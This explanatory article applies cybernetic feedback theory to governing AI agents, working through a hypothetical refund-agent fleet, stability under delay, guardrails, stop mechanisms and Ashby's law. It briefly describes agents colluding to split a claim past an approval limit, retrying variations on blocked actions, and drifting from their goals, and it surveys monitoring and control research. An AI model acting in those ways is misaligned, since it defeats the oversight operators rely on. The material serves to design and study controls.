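# Cybernetic Governance of AI Agents: Feedback and Control in Human-Agent and Agent-to-Agent Systems

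## What is cybernetic governance of AI agents?

Cybernetic governance uses feedback to keep a system within chosen bounds. It measures what the system is doing, compares the measurement with a goal and corrects the system while it runs. A thermostat governs a room's temperature this way, and cruise control governs a car's speed. The name and much of the theory come from cybernetics, the study of such feedback loops in machines, animals and organisations. Researchers and engineers now apply the term and the theory to AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Most of these agents are built around a large language model.

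An AI agent already contains a feedback loop that steers it through its task. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the text the agent has accumulated so far as the state of the system, the language model as the regulator, and the results from the agent's tools as the feedback. Cybernetic governance adds an outer loop in which the regulated system is the agent, or a whole population of agents, and the regulator is a program, a person, an institution or another agent.

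### The parts of a loop

A fictional online retailer uses a fleet of agents to answer complaints and grant refunds. It expects to refund about $10,000 an hour. Each agent may approve refunds of up to $100, and larger ones go to staff. Every hour, a program adds up the refunds, compares the total with $10,000, and lowers the approval limit if the total is too high or raises it if it is too low.

The table compares this loop with a thermostat. Its labels largely follow *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024), a set of slides from the design consultancy Dubberly Design Office.

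| Part | Thermostat | Refund fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated system | the room | the agents that grant refunds |
| Sensor | thermometer | the hourly refund total |
| Setpoint | 68°F | $10,000 an hour |
| Regulator | the thermostat's comparison of actual with desired temperature | the program that compares the total with $10,000 |
| Actuator | furnace or air conditioner | the amount an agent may approve alone |
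| Disturbance | the weather outside | a faulty batch of kettles, a fraud ring, a phrase that talks agents into generosity |

The regulator also needs a rule that turns a deviation into a correction. The simplest one, which Wang and colleagues take as their starting point, is

u = K(r − y)

where r is the setpoint, y the measured value, u the correction and K the gain, meaning how strongly the regulator responds to a deviation of a given size. If the retailer sets K at 0.01 and the hourly total comes in at $14,000, then u = 0.01 × (10,000 − 14,000) = −40, and the approval limit drops from $100 to $60.

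A loop like this controls the number its sensor measures. The total can stay at exactly $10,000 while the wrong customers get the money, so someone still has to judge whether the total reflects what the retailer wants.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose a rule close to this example in *The CASE Framework*. A company running many agents would set a target success rate for their decisions and treat the tolerated shortfall as an error budget, B = (1 − SLO) × N, where SLO (service-level objective) is the target rate and N is the number of decisions. With a target of 99.5% and 10,000 decisions, the budget allows 50 bad decisions. The agents get more freedom to act alone while most of the budget remains, and more of their decisions go to human review as it runs down. An empty budget stops any further expansion. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron write from experience of operating such platforms,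 but their three empirical studies survey incidents, tools and public deployments, and none tests this rule.

### Open loops and closed loops

Most software governance is open-loop, meaning that the control does not depend on what the system goes on to do. A written refund policy is open-loop, and so is a pre-release test in which the retailer runs its agents on a thousand old complaints and approves them if they do well. If, a month later, someone posts wording that reliably gets money out of the agents, payouts will rise, but the policy and the test result will not change. In a closed loop, the regulator lowers the limit when payouts rise, without needing to identify the cause.

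A feedback loop requires correction as well as measurement. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) puts the traffic in a company with 50 agents at more than 10,000 messages and other interactions an hour, and argues that existing monitoring tools only analyse this traffic afterwards and enforce nothing while the agents run. In cybernetic terms, these tools are sensors without actuators. The paper proposes a system to provide the missing enforcement, so it may overstate the gap. Audits do lead to corrections, but infrequently. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) objects to relying on a point-in-time audit alone because it acts only once, while agents' behaviour keeps varying. Janssen presents this argument as a qualitative application of cybernetic theory, not as a proof.

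Agents need a closed loop more than older automation did because an agent can handle the same case differently each time. A conventional refund program might pay whenever an item costing less than $50 came back within 30 days. A tester can list the cases, and the program will treat the same case the same way every time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define an agent as a system without such a fixed sequence, in which a language model decides which actions to take, how many and in what order while the task is under way. They write that for such a system "there is no single behavior to verify". Given the same complaint twice, a refund agent might look up the order and pay the first time, but the second time ask for a photograph, search the customer's history, consult a second agent and offer half the refund.

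The steps also interact. In another of their examples, an agent reads a company database and then emails an outsider. Each step may be permitted, but together they leak data, and an inspector who looks at only one of them will miss the leak. Telukunta and colleagues make the general point that certifying a program certifies its behaviour in fixed automation but not in agents.

That contrast is slightly overstated. Ordinary software of any significant size also has more execution paths than anyone tests, and testing agents still yields useful failure rates for the kinds of cases tested. But testing before release gives little assurance about conditions the tests didn't include. Kaptein and colleagues base their argument on the definition of an agent and report no experiments.

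Open-loop measures are still useful. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) uses a purchasing agent as an example and concludes that runtime checks work best when designers have already limited what the agent can do. For instance, the agent's credentials might work only on the systems it needs for purchasing, and a runtime check can compare each order with a list of approved vendors. The agent should also rank suppliers fairly, but the paper leaves that requirement mainly to design, audit and human review. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes enforcing a requirement at runtime if the relevant facts are observable, a rule can decide on them, and the decision can come before the action takes effect. For the refund fleet, "no payment above $100 without a person" meets all three conditions, but "treat customers kindly" probably fails the second.

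Feedback can also work against the goal. The refund loop is an example of negative feedback because a total above the setpoint triggers a correction that lowers it, so deviations shrink. In positive feedback, a deviation leads to more deviation in the same direction. Suppose the agents use earlier decisions as precedents. One overgenerous refund then makes the next a bit more likely, the two together make a third more likely still, and the fleet's refunds drift upwards without further outside influence. "Negative" and "positive" describe whether feedback reduces or amplifies a deviation, not whether it is good or bad. A fleet can easily contain both kinds of loop, and the approval limit then has to counteract the drift as well as pressure from customers.

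### From steam engines to organisations

"Cybernetics" and "governor" both come from the Greek *kybernetes*, meaning steersman. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation describes "governor" as a Latin corruption of the Greek word. In 1834, the physicist André-Marie Ampère used *cybernétique* for the science of government.

The theory starts with steam engines. James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), defined a governor as a part that keeps a machine's speed nearly uniform even when the driving power or the resistance varies. In James Watt's version, two arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and narrow the steam valve.

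Maxwell noticed that devices of this type only partly correct the engine's speed. If the driving power rises permanently, the engine settles at a higher speed than before, though the rise is much smaller than it would be without the device. He called these devices moderators. A true governor, in his usage, keeps increasing the resistance as long as the speed is above normal, which brings the engine back to normal.

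The refund fleet illustrates the difference. Suppose each dollar cut from the approval limit lowers the hourly total by $50, and a lasting rush of complaints would raise the total to $14,000 at the usual $100 limit. Under the rule u = K(r − y), where u is the departure from the usual limit, the program is a moderator. The limit settles at about $73 and the total at about $12,700, well above the $10,000 goal. If the program instead lowers the current limit every hour by one cent for each dollar of excess, the hourly totals run $14,000, $12,000, $11,000, $10,500 and on towards $10,000, while the limit approaches $20. Control engineers now call these two rules proportional and integral control. Maxwell also saw that a governor adjusted to act too strongly begins a "dancing motion" that shakes the machine. Whether this happens depends on gain and delay.

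The engineer Fleeming Jenkin created the governor behind that last observation. According to the Cavendish Laboratory's museum record, *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, it controlled the spinning coil in the experiments that determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. The record also describes Maxwell's paper as the foundation paper of cybernetics, but few people read the paper until the mathematician Norbert Wiener drew attention to it in *Cybernetics* (1948). Wiener's book named the field and extended feedback from machines to animals. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby then worked out how much variety a regulator needs, and the management theorist Stafford Beer applied the ideas to the organisation of companies.

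### Loops with people and loops among agents

In a human-agent loop, a person does at least one of three jobs, which are sensing, deciding and setting the goal. A manager who watches the refund total and changes the approval limit by hand is sensing and deciding. If a program takes over both jobs and the manager only sets the goal of $10,000, she is still part of the system, one level up. Dubberly Design Office gives the example of someone who sets a thermostat to 68°F, feels cold and moves it to 70°F. The person is regulating the goal that the thermostat uses to regulate the room.

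In an agent-to-agent loop, the agents or the protocol they share do the sensing and correcting. The retailer could drop the central program, let every agent read the running total, and have each one lower its own limit as the total nears $10,000. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a reference design for large agent systems, argues that agents have to coordinate because acts that are each permitted can work against one another or amplify one another. It also warns that agents can agree on something that breaks a policy, and that one of them may be compromised. Two refund agents could agree to split a $180 claim into two payments of $90. The design therefore treats an agreement among agents as a proposal, which takes effect only when a separate authority accepts it.

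Systems also differ in who owns the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "singular governance" for systems in which one organisation sets the objectives and permissions of every agent, and treats this as the first of three tiers. The refund fleet belongs in this tier, however the retailer builds the loop. Once customers send their own agents to argue for refunds, the retailer can still lower the limit on its own side, but it has no actuator for controlling the customers' agents.

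### How exact is the label?

Writers use "cybernetic" for anything from a set of differential equations to a general liking for feedback. A fair test is whether the writer can name the measured quantity, the setpoint, the actuator, and the delay between a change and its correction taking effect. For the refund fleet, the measured quantity is the hourly total, the setpoint is $10,000, and the actuator is the approval limit. The delay is up to an hour, since a surge that starts just after one count shows up only in the next. Janssen similarly says that a regulator can hold a legal requirement only if it is measurable, a channel senses it, and a decision rule and an intervention depend on it. That list should also include delay, because a correct intervention can still arrive after the money has gone.

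*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) takes one of the more mathematically exact approaches. It models an AI agent inside a control loop for a physical system such as a vehicle, with separate delays for the agent's tools, learning and revision of goals. It then derives stability conditions that relate how fast the agent adapts, how often it switches strategy and how late its decisions come. The paper also distinguishes autonomy, which is acting unaided under a fixed rule, from agency, which is changing the rule while running. A thermostat has autonomy but not agency. The results hold for systems that fit the equations, which a refund department may not.

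*The CASE Framework* falls somewhere in the middle. Its error budget has a measured quantity, a target and an actuator, but no term for delay. Telukunta and colleagues concede that their equations state conditions for governance and do not derive closed-form results.

Jiříčková's *Towards Fourth-Order Cybernetics in AI Governance* (2025) uses cybernetics loosely. It proposes that small firms treat governance as a process that revises its own rules in light of experience. The paper lists measures to monitor, such as accuracy, fairness and client satisfaction, and one example includes a monthly review. But it sets no target values for these measures and doesn't say how large a correction a given deviation requires. The advice may well be good, and Jiříčková criticizes one-time governance setup for the same reason engineers criticize open loops. But feedback is a metaphor here, so a stability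 condition like Maxwell's can't be applied to the proposal.

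## When does feedback steady a system, and when does it unsettle it?

A feedback loop responds to a deviation that it measured some time ago. If the system has changed since then, the correction may be too large or in the wrong direction. Whether this happens depends mainly on the loop's gain and delay.

### Gain and delay

In the integral version of the refund loop, the program cuts the approval limit by one cent for each dollar of excess. Since a dollar off the limit takes $50 off the hourly total, every correction removes half of the excess it responds to. This equation describes the loop:

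x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−d)

Here x(t) is the fleet's deviation from its $10,000 target in hour t, and d is the age, in hours, of the reading that the program uses. K is now the gain of the whole loop, which is the program's response multiplied by the fleet's reaction to it, or 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If the program cut the limit by 1.6 cents per dollar instead, K would be 0.8.

With no delay, the equation becomes x(t+1) = (1 − K)·x(t), so each hour multiplies the deviation by 1 − K. The deviation dies out if K is above 0 and below 2. At K = 1 it disappears in one hour. Between 1 and 2, the fleet overshoots its target every hour, but by less each time. Above 2, each overshoot is bigger than the one before.

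Delay lowers this ceiling to 1 if the readings are one hour old, and to about 0.62 if they are two hours old. The table shows the deviations, in hundreds of dollars, for K = 0.8 in all three cases after a lasting rush of complaints pushes the total from $10,000 to $11,000.

| Hour | No delay | One-hour delay | Two-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
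| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.8 | −14 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

Depending on how old the readings are, the same correction settles the fleet at once, makes it swing for a while, or drives it further and further from the target. When the readings are old, the program corrects an excess it has already dealt with. At a two-hour delay, it reads an excess of 10 three times before its first correction shows up, and it subtracts 8 each time. The total correction is 24, which leaves the fleet 14 below target.

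Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gives the ceiling for any whole number of steps, building on a mathematical result from 1994:

K < 2 sin(π / (4d + 2))

At a delay of five steps, the ceiling on the gain is 0.285, and for longer delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the ceiling. Itkin's full model is a network of agents that also move towards one another's beliefs. If the agents' messages arrive as late as the corrections, the sum of the two gains has to stay below the ceiling.

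In a real fleet the swings would eventually stop growing, because the approval limit can't go below zero. The total would then keep swinging between bounds. Itkin simulated a ten-node network in which corrections level off for large errors. The tested gains were spaced 3% apart, and lasting swings began at the predicted gain to within that spacing.

With a gain just below the ceiling, the system still swings a lot before it settles. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives a stricter limit, d^d/(d+1)^(d+1), which is 0.25 for a delay of one step and about 0.15 for two. Under a further technical condition, this limit guarantees stability even if the gain and the delay vary from step to step. When both are constant, the limit is also the highest gain at which the fleet approaches its target without overshooting. But a low gain makes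 the correction slow. With K = 0.1 and a two-hour delay, more than half of the excess remains after seven hours.

Another remedy is to wait for each correction to show up in the readings before making the next. If the program still has two-hour-old readings and K = 0.8 but acts only every third hour, the deviation goes from 10 to 2 at hour 3 and to 0.4 at hour 6. But a new fraud ring may then have three hours to work before the program responds.

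### Overcorrection in language models

Agents exchange sentences rather than numbers, so it isn't obvious that they behave like this equation. Itkin tested whether they do, using six language models. Groups of three agents estimated quantities with known answers. In each round, a program outside the models compared each agent's estimate with the right answer and suggested a new estimate that would remove half of the error. The agents were told to follow the suggestions and one another's estimates, and to use no outside knowledge. Removing half of the error corresponds to a gain of 0.5, which is well below the ceiling when the program uses current estimates and well above it when the estimates are five rounds old.

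Each model completed 24 runs per condition. The agents' average moved noticeably above and below the right answer in 0 to 4% of runs when estimates were current and in 58 to 100% when they were five rounds old, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that language models can pass on a delayed correction accurately enough to reproduce the swings. It's weaker evidence about real fact-checking, since the program had the answers and the experiment imposed the correction rule. Itkin's larger study came closer to ordinary conditions. Three agents discussed 400 factual questions with four peers that always gave wrong answers, while a verifier commented on either their current answers or answers five rounds old. After 226,800 requests to the model, the results were inconclusive about whether the lag made errors fluctuate more or less, mostly because the agents often declined to answer.

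*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that stability is a property of the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its actions, and not of the model. On this view, a better model makes fewer errors, but the harness determines what happens after an error. The paper is right that an agent shouldn't be judged by its model alone, but Itkin's results suggest that the model also affects stability. Under the same program and the same lag, Mistral-Nemo-12B overshot in 58% of runs and Qwen3-14B in all of them. The gain includes the regulated system's reaction, which differs between models.

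*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) reports the same dependence in a simulation of 240 simple agents, none of which used a language model. The agents profit from misbehaviour and are punished based on out-of-date alarms. Those that reacted directly to punishment were stable without delay, but 96% of their runs had large swings once the delay exceeded eight steps. Agents with fixed behaviour never swung at any delay, because punishment didn't change what they did, so there was no feedback loop to destabilise.

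Overcorrection also occurs when a single model revises its own work. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 440 reasoning tasks. When the model was simply asked to reconsider, its estimated error rose in 22.7% of tasks, and in 14.5% it changed its answer and then changed it back. Accuracy rose only from 58.4% to 61.2%.

Their own system tries to locate the error and requests a specific repair. If the estimated error rises, the system returns to the previous version. It stops when the estimate levels off or after three rounds. In one example, a shop takes 20% off a price, then 15% off the reduced price, and the model gives the total discount as 35%. The system prompts the model to show the multiplication, and the model corrects its answer to 32%. Across all tasks, accuracy reached 79.8%, the estimated error rose in 8.2% of tasks, and answers flipped back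 in 3.6%.

Those figures probably overstate the method's benefit. GPT-4 also wrote the tasks, though two people checked them. Taking the most common of five answers, without correction, already gave 67.5%. The detector that decides when to go back to an earlier version also supplies the error estimates behind the 8.2%, so the method is partly evaluated by one of its own components. On MATH, a public set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 59.6%, a smaller gain but one that doesn't depend on tasks written for the study.

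### Telling an agent why its action was blocked

A guardrail is a program or model that checks an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. The simplest kind either allows the action or ends the run. A newer kind sends the agent the reason for blocking the action, and the agent then plans again.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a guardrail of this newer kind. When it blocks an action, it gives a short reason, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. The system doesn't change during this exchange, so the guardrail's reading can't go out of date as the refund program's can, but the agent has to wait at every check.

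Feeding the verdict back to the agent also appears to preserve more useful work than ending the run. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares the two approaches on AgentDojo and ASB, test suites that include attacks on agents. Guardrails that ended the run made agents safer, but the agents completed fewer legitimate tasks, whereas returning feedback improved both safety and task completion. *ToolSafe* notes that the feedback may add some delay but describes it as tolerable.

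Designers choose how much the feedback tells the agent. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the feedback describes the problem but not its severity. The agent decides whether to refuse the task or revise its action, and the guardrail checks any revised action. In control terms, the guardrail gives the direction of the correction and the agent determines its size, so part of the gain depends on the model and the designer can't set it directly.

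An agent may also keep proposing variations on a forbidden action. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) therefore limits retries. Once the agent has used them up, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the exchange.

Telukunta and colleagues compare such retries to windup, a problem with integral control. Suppose the refund fleet's approval limit has reached zero, but refunds approved by staff keep the total $4,000 too high. A program that keeps subtracting $40 an hour will have a "limit" of −$200 after five hours. When the rush ends, agents can't approve anything until the number has climbed back above zero. Telukunta and colleagues argue that refusals and failed attempts similarly pile up in an agent's context and cause retry storms, so the system should trim them from the context. They also suggest making guardrails strict for risky or unfamiliar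 tasks and more relaxed for well-tested ones, which control engineers call gain scheduling. Both ideas seem sensible, but they rest on analogy, and the paper reports no controlled test of either.

### What logs and stop mechanisms have to do

A good gain doesn't help if the sensor misses the problem or the actuator can't fix it. Control theory calls these two requirements observability and controllability.

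A system is *observable* if you can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. The hourly refund total isn't enough, because it doesn't show who got the money. To make the system observable, the log has to record each claim, the evidence the agent looked at, the tools it used and the reason it gave. Telukunta and colleagues conclude more generally that if an agent drifts in a way its logs don't show, no amount of analysis will reveal it.

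Logs also have to separate what an agent intended from what happened. *MobileGrail* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phone apps, records an effect only after it has allowed the action and the effect has been confirmed. If the refund fleet logged a refund as soon as an agent decided to pay it, the program would count payments the bank had rejected and tighten the limit for no reason.

Some researchers look for the state inside the model. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work that treats a language model as a dynamical system and analyses its internal representations in terms of observability and controllability. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't inspect those representations, so it has to infer the state from its logs alone.

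A system is *controllable* if its actuators can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Telukunta and colleagues propose a weaker but more practical requirement. The available interventions, such as changing the agent's prompt, withdrawing a tool or shutting it down, must be able to return the agent to safety from any state it can reach.

An ordinary stop command may not meet even this standard. If the retailer shuts down an agent after it has cancelled an order but before it has sent the refund, the customer has neither the kettle nor the money. A proper stop mechanism would finish or reverse the transaction and stop any helper agents and scheduled jobs the agent had started. Lowering the approval limit does none of this and can't recover money already paid out. Testing the stop command only on idle agents will not reveal these problems.

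A system is *stable* if a small disturbance stays small, and asymptotically stable if the disturbance also dies away. Engineers often prove this with a Lyapunov function, a number that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system runs. The height of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl is a rough analogy. For the refund fleet with no delay, the square of the deviation is a Lyapunov function, and at K = 0.8 it falls by 96% every hour.

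With a one-hour delay, the deviation alone is no longer enough. It goes from 2 to −6 to −7.6 between hours 2 and 4, even though the fleet is on its way to settling. A suitable function has to include the previous hour as well:

V = x(t)² − x(t)·x(t−1) + K·x(t−1)²

Substituting the loop equation shows that V is multiplied by K every hour. At K = 0.8, V falls 20% an hour, from 80 in hour 1 to 64 and then 51.2, while the deviation swings. At K = 1, V never falls, so K must stay below 1. An alarm based only on the latest deviation would report a failure at hour 4, even though the loop was working.

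Telukunta and colleagues propose the same kind of test for agents. Designers would choose a measure of how far an agent is outside its safe range, and if the measure didn't fall within a set number of steps, control would pass to a fallback procedure or a person. One signal they suggest is the distance in meaning between the agent's current plan and its instructions, as computed by a language model. Because any one signal is noisy, they would combine several and review more of the agent's work when the combined estimate is uncertain. But nobody has shown that a smaller distance in meaning makes an agent safer. In the refund loop, V comes from the equation, so a fall in V proves that the loop is settling. An agent has no such equation, and its score may fall only because it describes its plans in more reassuring words.

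### Agents that change their own rules

So far the rule linking readings to corrections has stayed fixed. Eslami and Yu (March 2026) ask what happens when the regulator is an agent that can change that rule as it runs. They distinguish five levels of agency, each including the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the agent can change while running | If an agent ran the refund loop |
|---|---|---|
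| 1 | Nothing | It applies a fixed correction rule |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | It adjusts the gain after each day's results |
| 3 | Which ready-made strategy or tool it uses | It switches between lowering the limit and demanding photographs |
| 4 | How the parts of its workflow connect | It adds a forecasting step before each correction |
| 5 | Its goals and design | It replaces the hourly target with a target for customer satisfaction |

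Each power can be safe when used alone and slowly. But Eslami and Yu show that the powers draw on one margin, so a combination can be unstable even if every part of it is acceptable. They write the requirement as a stability budget:

γ > L_θ·ρ + L_d·η + β·τ̄ + ln(ν_σ)/τ_σ + ln(ν_c)/τ_c

The margin, γ, is the rate at which the system returns to its goal when the agent leaves its rules alone. Everything on the right uses some of it up:

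- **Adaptation** costs L_θ·ρ, where ρ is the fastest rate at which the agent adjusts its parameters, and L_θ measures how sensitive the system is to those adjustments.
- **Redesign** costs L_d·η, which is the same product for gradual changes to the agent's goals and design.
- **Delay** costs β·τ̄, where τ̄ is the longest total delay from reasoning, calling tools, switching and revising goals, and β is the system's sensitivity to it.
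- **Strategy switching** costs ln(ν_σ)/τ_σ. A switch can suddenly raise the Lyapunov function by up to a factor of ν_σ, and τ_σ is the average time between switches.
- **Reconfiguration** costs ln(ν_c)/τ_c, by the same reasoning, each time the agent rearranges its workflow.

Dwell time is how long a system stays in one strategy before switching to another. Switching between two strategies can make a system unstable even if each strategy is stable on its own, because each switch can set the system back before it has recovered from the last one. In Eslami and Yu's simulation, a switch can multiply the Lyapunov function by 2.2, and the function then decays at a rate γ of 0.609 per second. It takes ln(2.2)/0.609 ≈ 1.3 seconds to fall by the same factor, so the predicted minimum average dwell time is about 1.3 seconds.

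Hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for switching in each direction, is a simple way to enforce a minimum time between switches. The retailer might move to strict checks when the total rises above $11,000 and return to normal checks only when it falls below $9,000. If the total can't change by more than $500 an hour, at least four hours must pass between switches. With a single threshold at $10,000, the fleet could switch every hour. The drawback of the wider band is that the total could sit at $10,900 all week without triggering strict checks.

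The simulated system has two variables and two controllers, each of which is stable alone. Eslami and Yu report that, with no delay or adaptation, the system became stable at a dwell time of about 1.2 seconds, close to the predicted 1.30, but the caption of their stability map gives about 1.35. This small discrepancy matters because the theorem guarantees stability above 1.30. A boundary at 1.2 would make the guarantee slightly conservative, as it should be, but one at 1.35 would mean that the guarantee failed for some dwell times or that the constants used to calculate it were slightly off.

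Small delays have a large effect in this system. With Eslami and Yu's value of 2.5 for β, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the minimum dwell time from 1.30 to about 2.2 seconds. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the budget can't guarantee stability at any dwell time. Language-model agents often take several seconds to call a tool, but that doesn't make them unstable, because the effect of a delay depends heavily on the system's constants, and a refund department changes far more slowly than this simulated system.

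Eslami and Yu also ran two simulations that combined adaptation, delay and switching. Each switch also counted as a reconfiguration, so a single term covers both.

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Switching and reconfiguration | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Total cost | 0.392 | 5.271 |
| Margin γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |

They conclude that the sign of the remaining margin reliably predicts instability. Two runs can't support this. The unstable run exceeded the budget almost ninefold, and its adaptation cost alone was more than four times the margin, so the two runs provide little evidence about systems near the limit. The theorem doesn't support the conclusion either, because its condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A system within budget is stable if the assumptions hold, but a system over budget may also be stable.

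Nobody has yet measured the budget's constants for a language-model agent, which would be necessary to apply it. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that measuring them may be hard. Their analysis also leaves out misunderstandings of language and covers only one agent. With several agents, one might control the adaptation rate and another the switching, so no single agent could tell whether the budget was holding. They suggest a shared budget or a supervisor, but leave the details to later work. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in physical and multi-agent control systems, also finds that researchers across the field have hardly analysed how stability is affected when a language model decides when to switch modes.

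The budget is still useful as a list of factors that trade off against one another. A team that gives its agent a slower but better reasoning model adds delay, and might reasonably compensate by making the agent switch strategies less often. The mathematics supports switching less often, but can't yet be used to calculate how much less.

### Holding a goal and revising it

Stability isn't always good, because a feedback loop can hold a system at a goal that has stopped making sense. If a batch of faulty kettles entitles thousands of customers to refunds, a program that keeps total refunds at $10,000 an hour is working exactly as designed, but customers aren't getting the refunds they are owed.

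Ashby's answer to this problem was ultrastability, which combines two loops. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a fast loop keeps the system within its current bounds, and a slow loop changes the bounds if the system keeps crossing them despite the fast loop's corrections. In the refund fleet, the fast loop adjusts the approval limit every hour. If the total stayed too high for three days with the limit at its minimum, the slow loop might trigger a review of the $10,000 target.

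Wang and colleagues (May 2026) apply this idea to goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its original task during a long run. They believe the task gets lost as tool results, error messages and subtasks build up in the agent's context. Their fast loop would repeat the original task at intervals, keep an explicit list of current goals, and make the agent replan when it seems to be drifting. The slow loop would reformulate the goal, break it into new parts or ask a person. They warn that a system that merges the two jobs will become either too rigid or too ready to change its goal.

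Goal drift is well documented. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in runs of more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. All the agents tested drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure. The report also found signs that the agents followed patterns in their context more as it grew.

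That last finding raises a doubt about the fast loop. If an agent drifts because it imitates its own recent behaviour, repeating a one-sentence instruction may do little against thousands of lines of examples that contradict it. Removing some of those examples might work better. Wang and colleagues' position paper tests neither method.

A more serious problem is that the slow loop revises the goal when an agent keeps violating it, but the agent may be violating it because the agent has drifted. A slow loop that used only the violations would sometimes change the goal to match the drift. In the refund fleet, a high total could come from faulty kettles or from agents that have become too generous, and only faulty kettles justify a higher target. The total would be high in either case, so the slow loop needs evidence that the fast loop doesn't use, such as returned kettles. Where such evidence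 is missing, asking a person is the safest of Wang and colleagues' three options.

The slow loop also has to be slow enough for the approval limit to settle between changes to the target. If the retailer changed the target every two hours, before the limit had settled, each new target would act as another disturbance. The reasoning behind dwell time applies here too, so the retailer should let the fleet settle before deciding that the goal was wrong.

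## How much must a regulator know and be able to do?

Gain and delay determine whether corrections steady a system, but the regulator also needs a suitable correction to make. A program that can only switch between two approval limits has only two possible responses to any problem, however well it times them. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on the variation in outcomes that remains after such a program responds. Variety means the number of distinguishable states or responses, or the logarithm of that number.

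### Ashby's game

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby treats regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A source of disturbance, D, picks a row. The regulator, R, sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the two cross, and R tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

Suppose the refund fleet faces eight kinds of hour, which differ in how far the total would exceed its $10,000 target if the program did nothing. The excess ranges from $0 to $7,000 in steps of $1,000. The program can either leave the approval limit at $100 or cut it to $20, which reduces the total by $4,000. The entries show the remaining excess in thousands of dollars.

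| Excess if the program does nothing | Leave the limit | Cut the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −4 |
| 1 | **1** | −3 |
| 2 | **2** | −2 |
| 3 | **3** | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | **0** |
| 5 | 5 | **1** |
| 6 | 6 | **2** |
| 7 | 7 | **3** |

The choices in bold leave four different outcomes, and no strategy leaves fewer. No outcome appears twice in a column, so two disturbances can lead to the same outcome only if the program responds to them differently. With two responses, at most two disturbances can share an outcome, so eight disturbances produce at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes.

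The same argument works for any table without repeats in a column. If there are r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Here V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses. Eight disturbances have 3 bits of variety and two responses have 1 bit, so the outcomes have at least 2 bits, which means at least four different outcomes.

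The law gives a minimum number of outcomes, which the regulator may be unable to reach. Ashby's example has nine disturbances and three responses, so the minimum is three outcomes, but the entries in his table prevent the regulator from getting below five. The law also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are. If the refund program's cut took only $1,000 off the total, its best strategy would still leave four outcomes, but they would be excesses of $0, $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the worst overspend would be twice as large as before.

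### What the law assumes

In Ashby's game, the regulator gets information about the disturbance before acting, an arrangement that Conant and Ashby (1970) call cause-controlled in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The refund program is what they call error-controlled, because it gets only the total, after the money has gone. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat when its blood cools, but the skin senses cold air earlier, so the cow normally starts warming itself before its blood temperature has dropped. They argue that error control is inferior because some error has to occur before the correction can begin. A recall notice from the kettle supplier would give the retailer the same kind of early warning that the cow gets from its skin.

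Ashby also assumes at first that no outcome appears twice in a column, which means that the surroundings absorb nothing by themselves. He then relaxes this. If up to k disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, the law becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R

The $100 limit on each agent's approvals has this effect. Whether a customer claims $500, $5,000 or $50,000 for a kettle, the agent can't pay, and the claim goes to staff. Ashby compares a tortoise, whose shell makes bites and blows nearly harmless, with a fencer, who has to watch each attack and parry it. Both are protected, but only the fencer needs information about the attack.

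People often quote a stronger form of the law, in which a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, reject that form because it leaves out absorption. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet these two actions are normally enough for it to find food and escape many kinds of poison. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use the strong form in their design principle for language-model agents. They require both an agent's possible outputs and its internal states to match the variety of its environment, which is more than Ashby proved necessary.

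### Corrections as information

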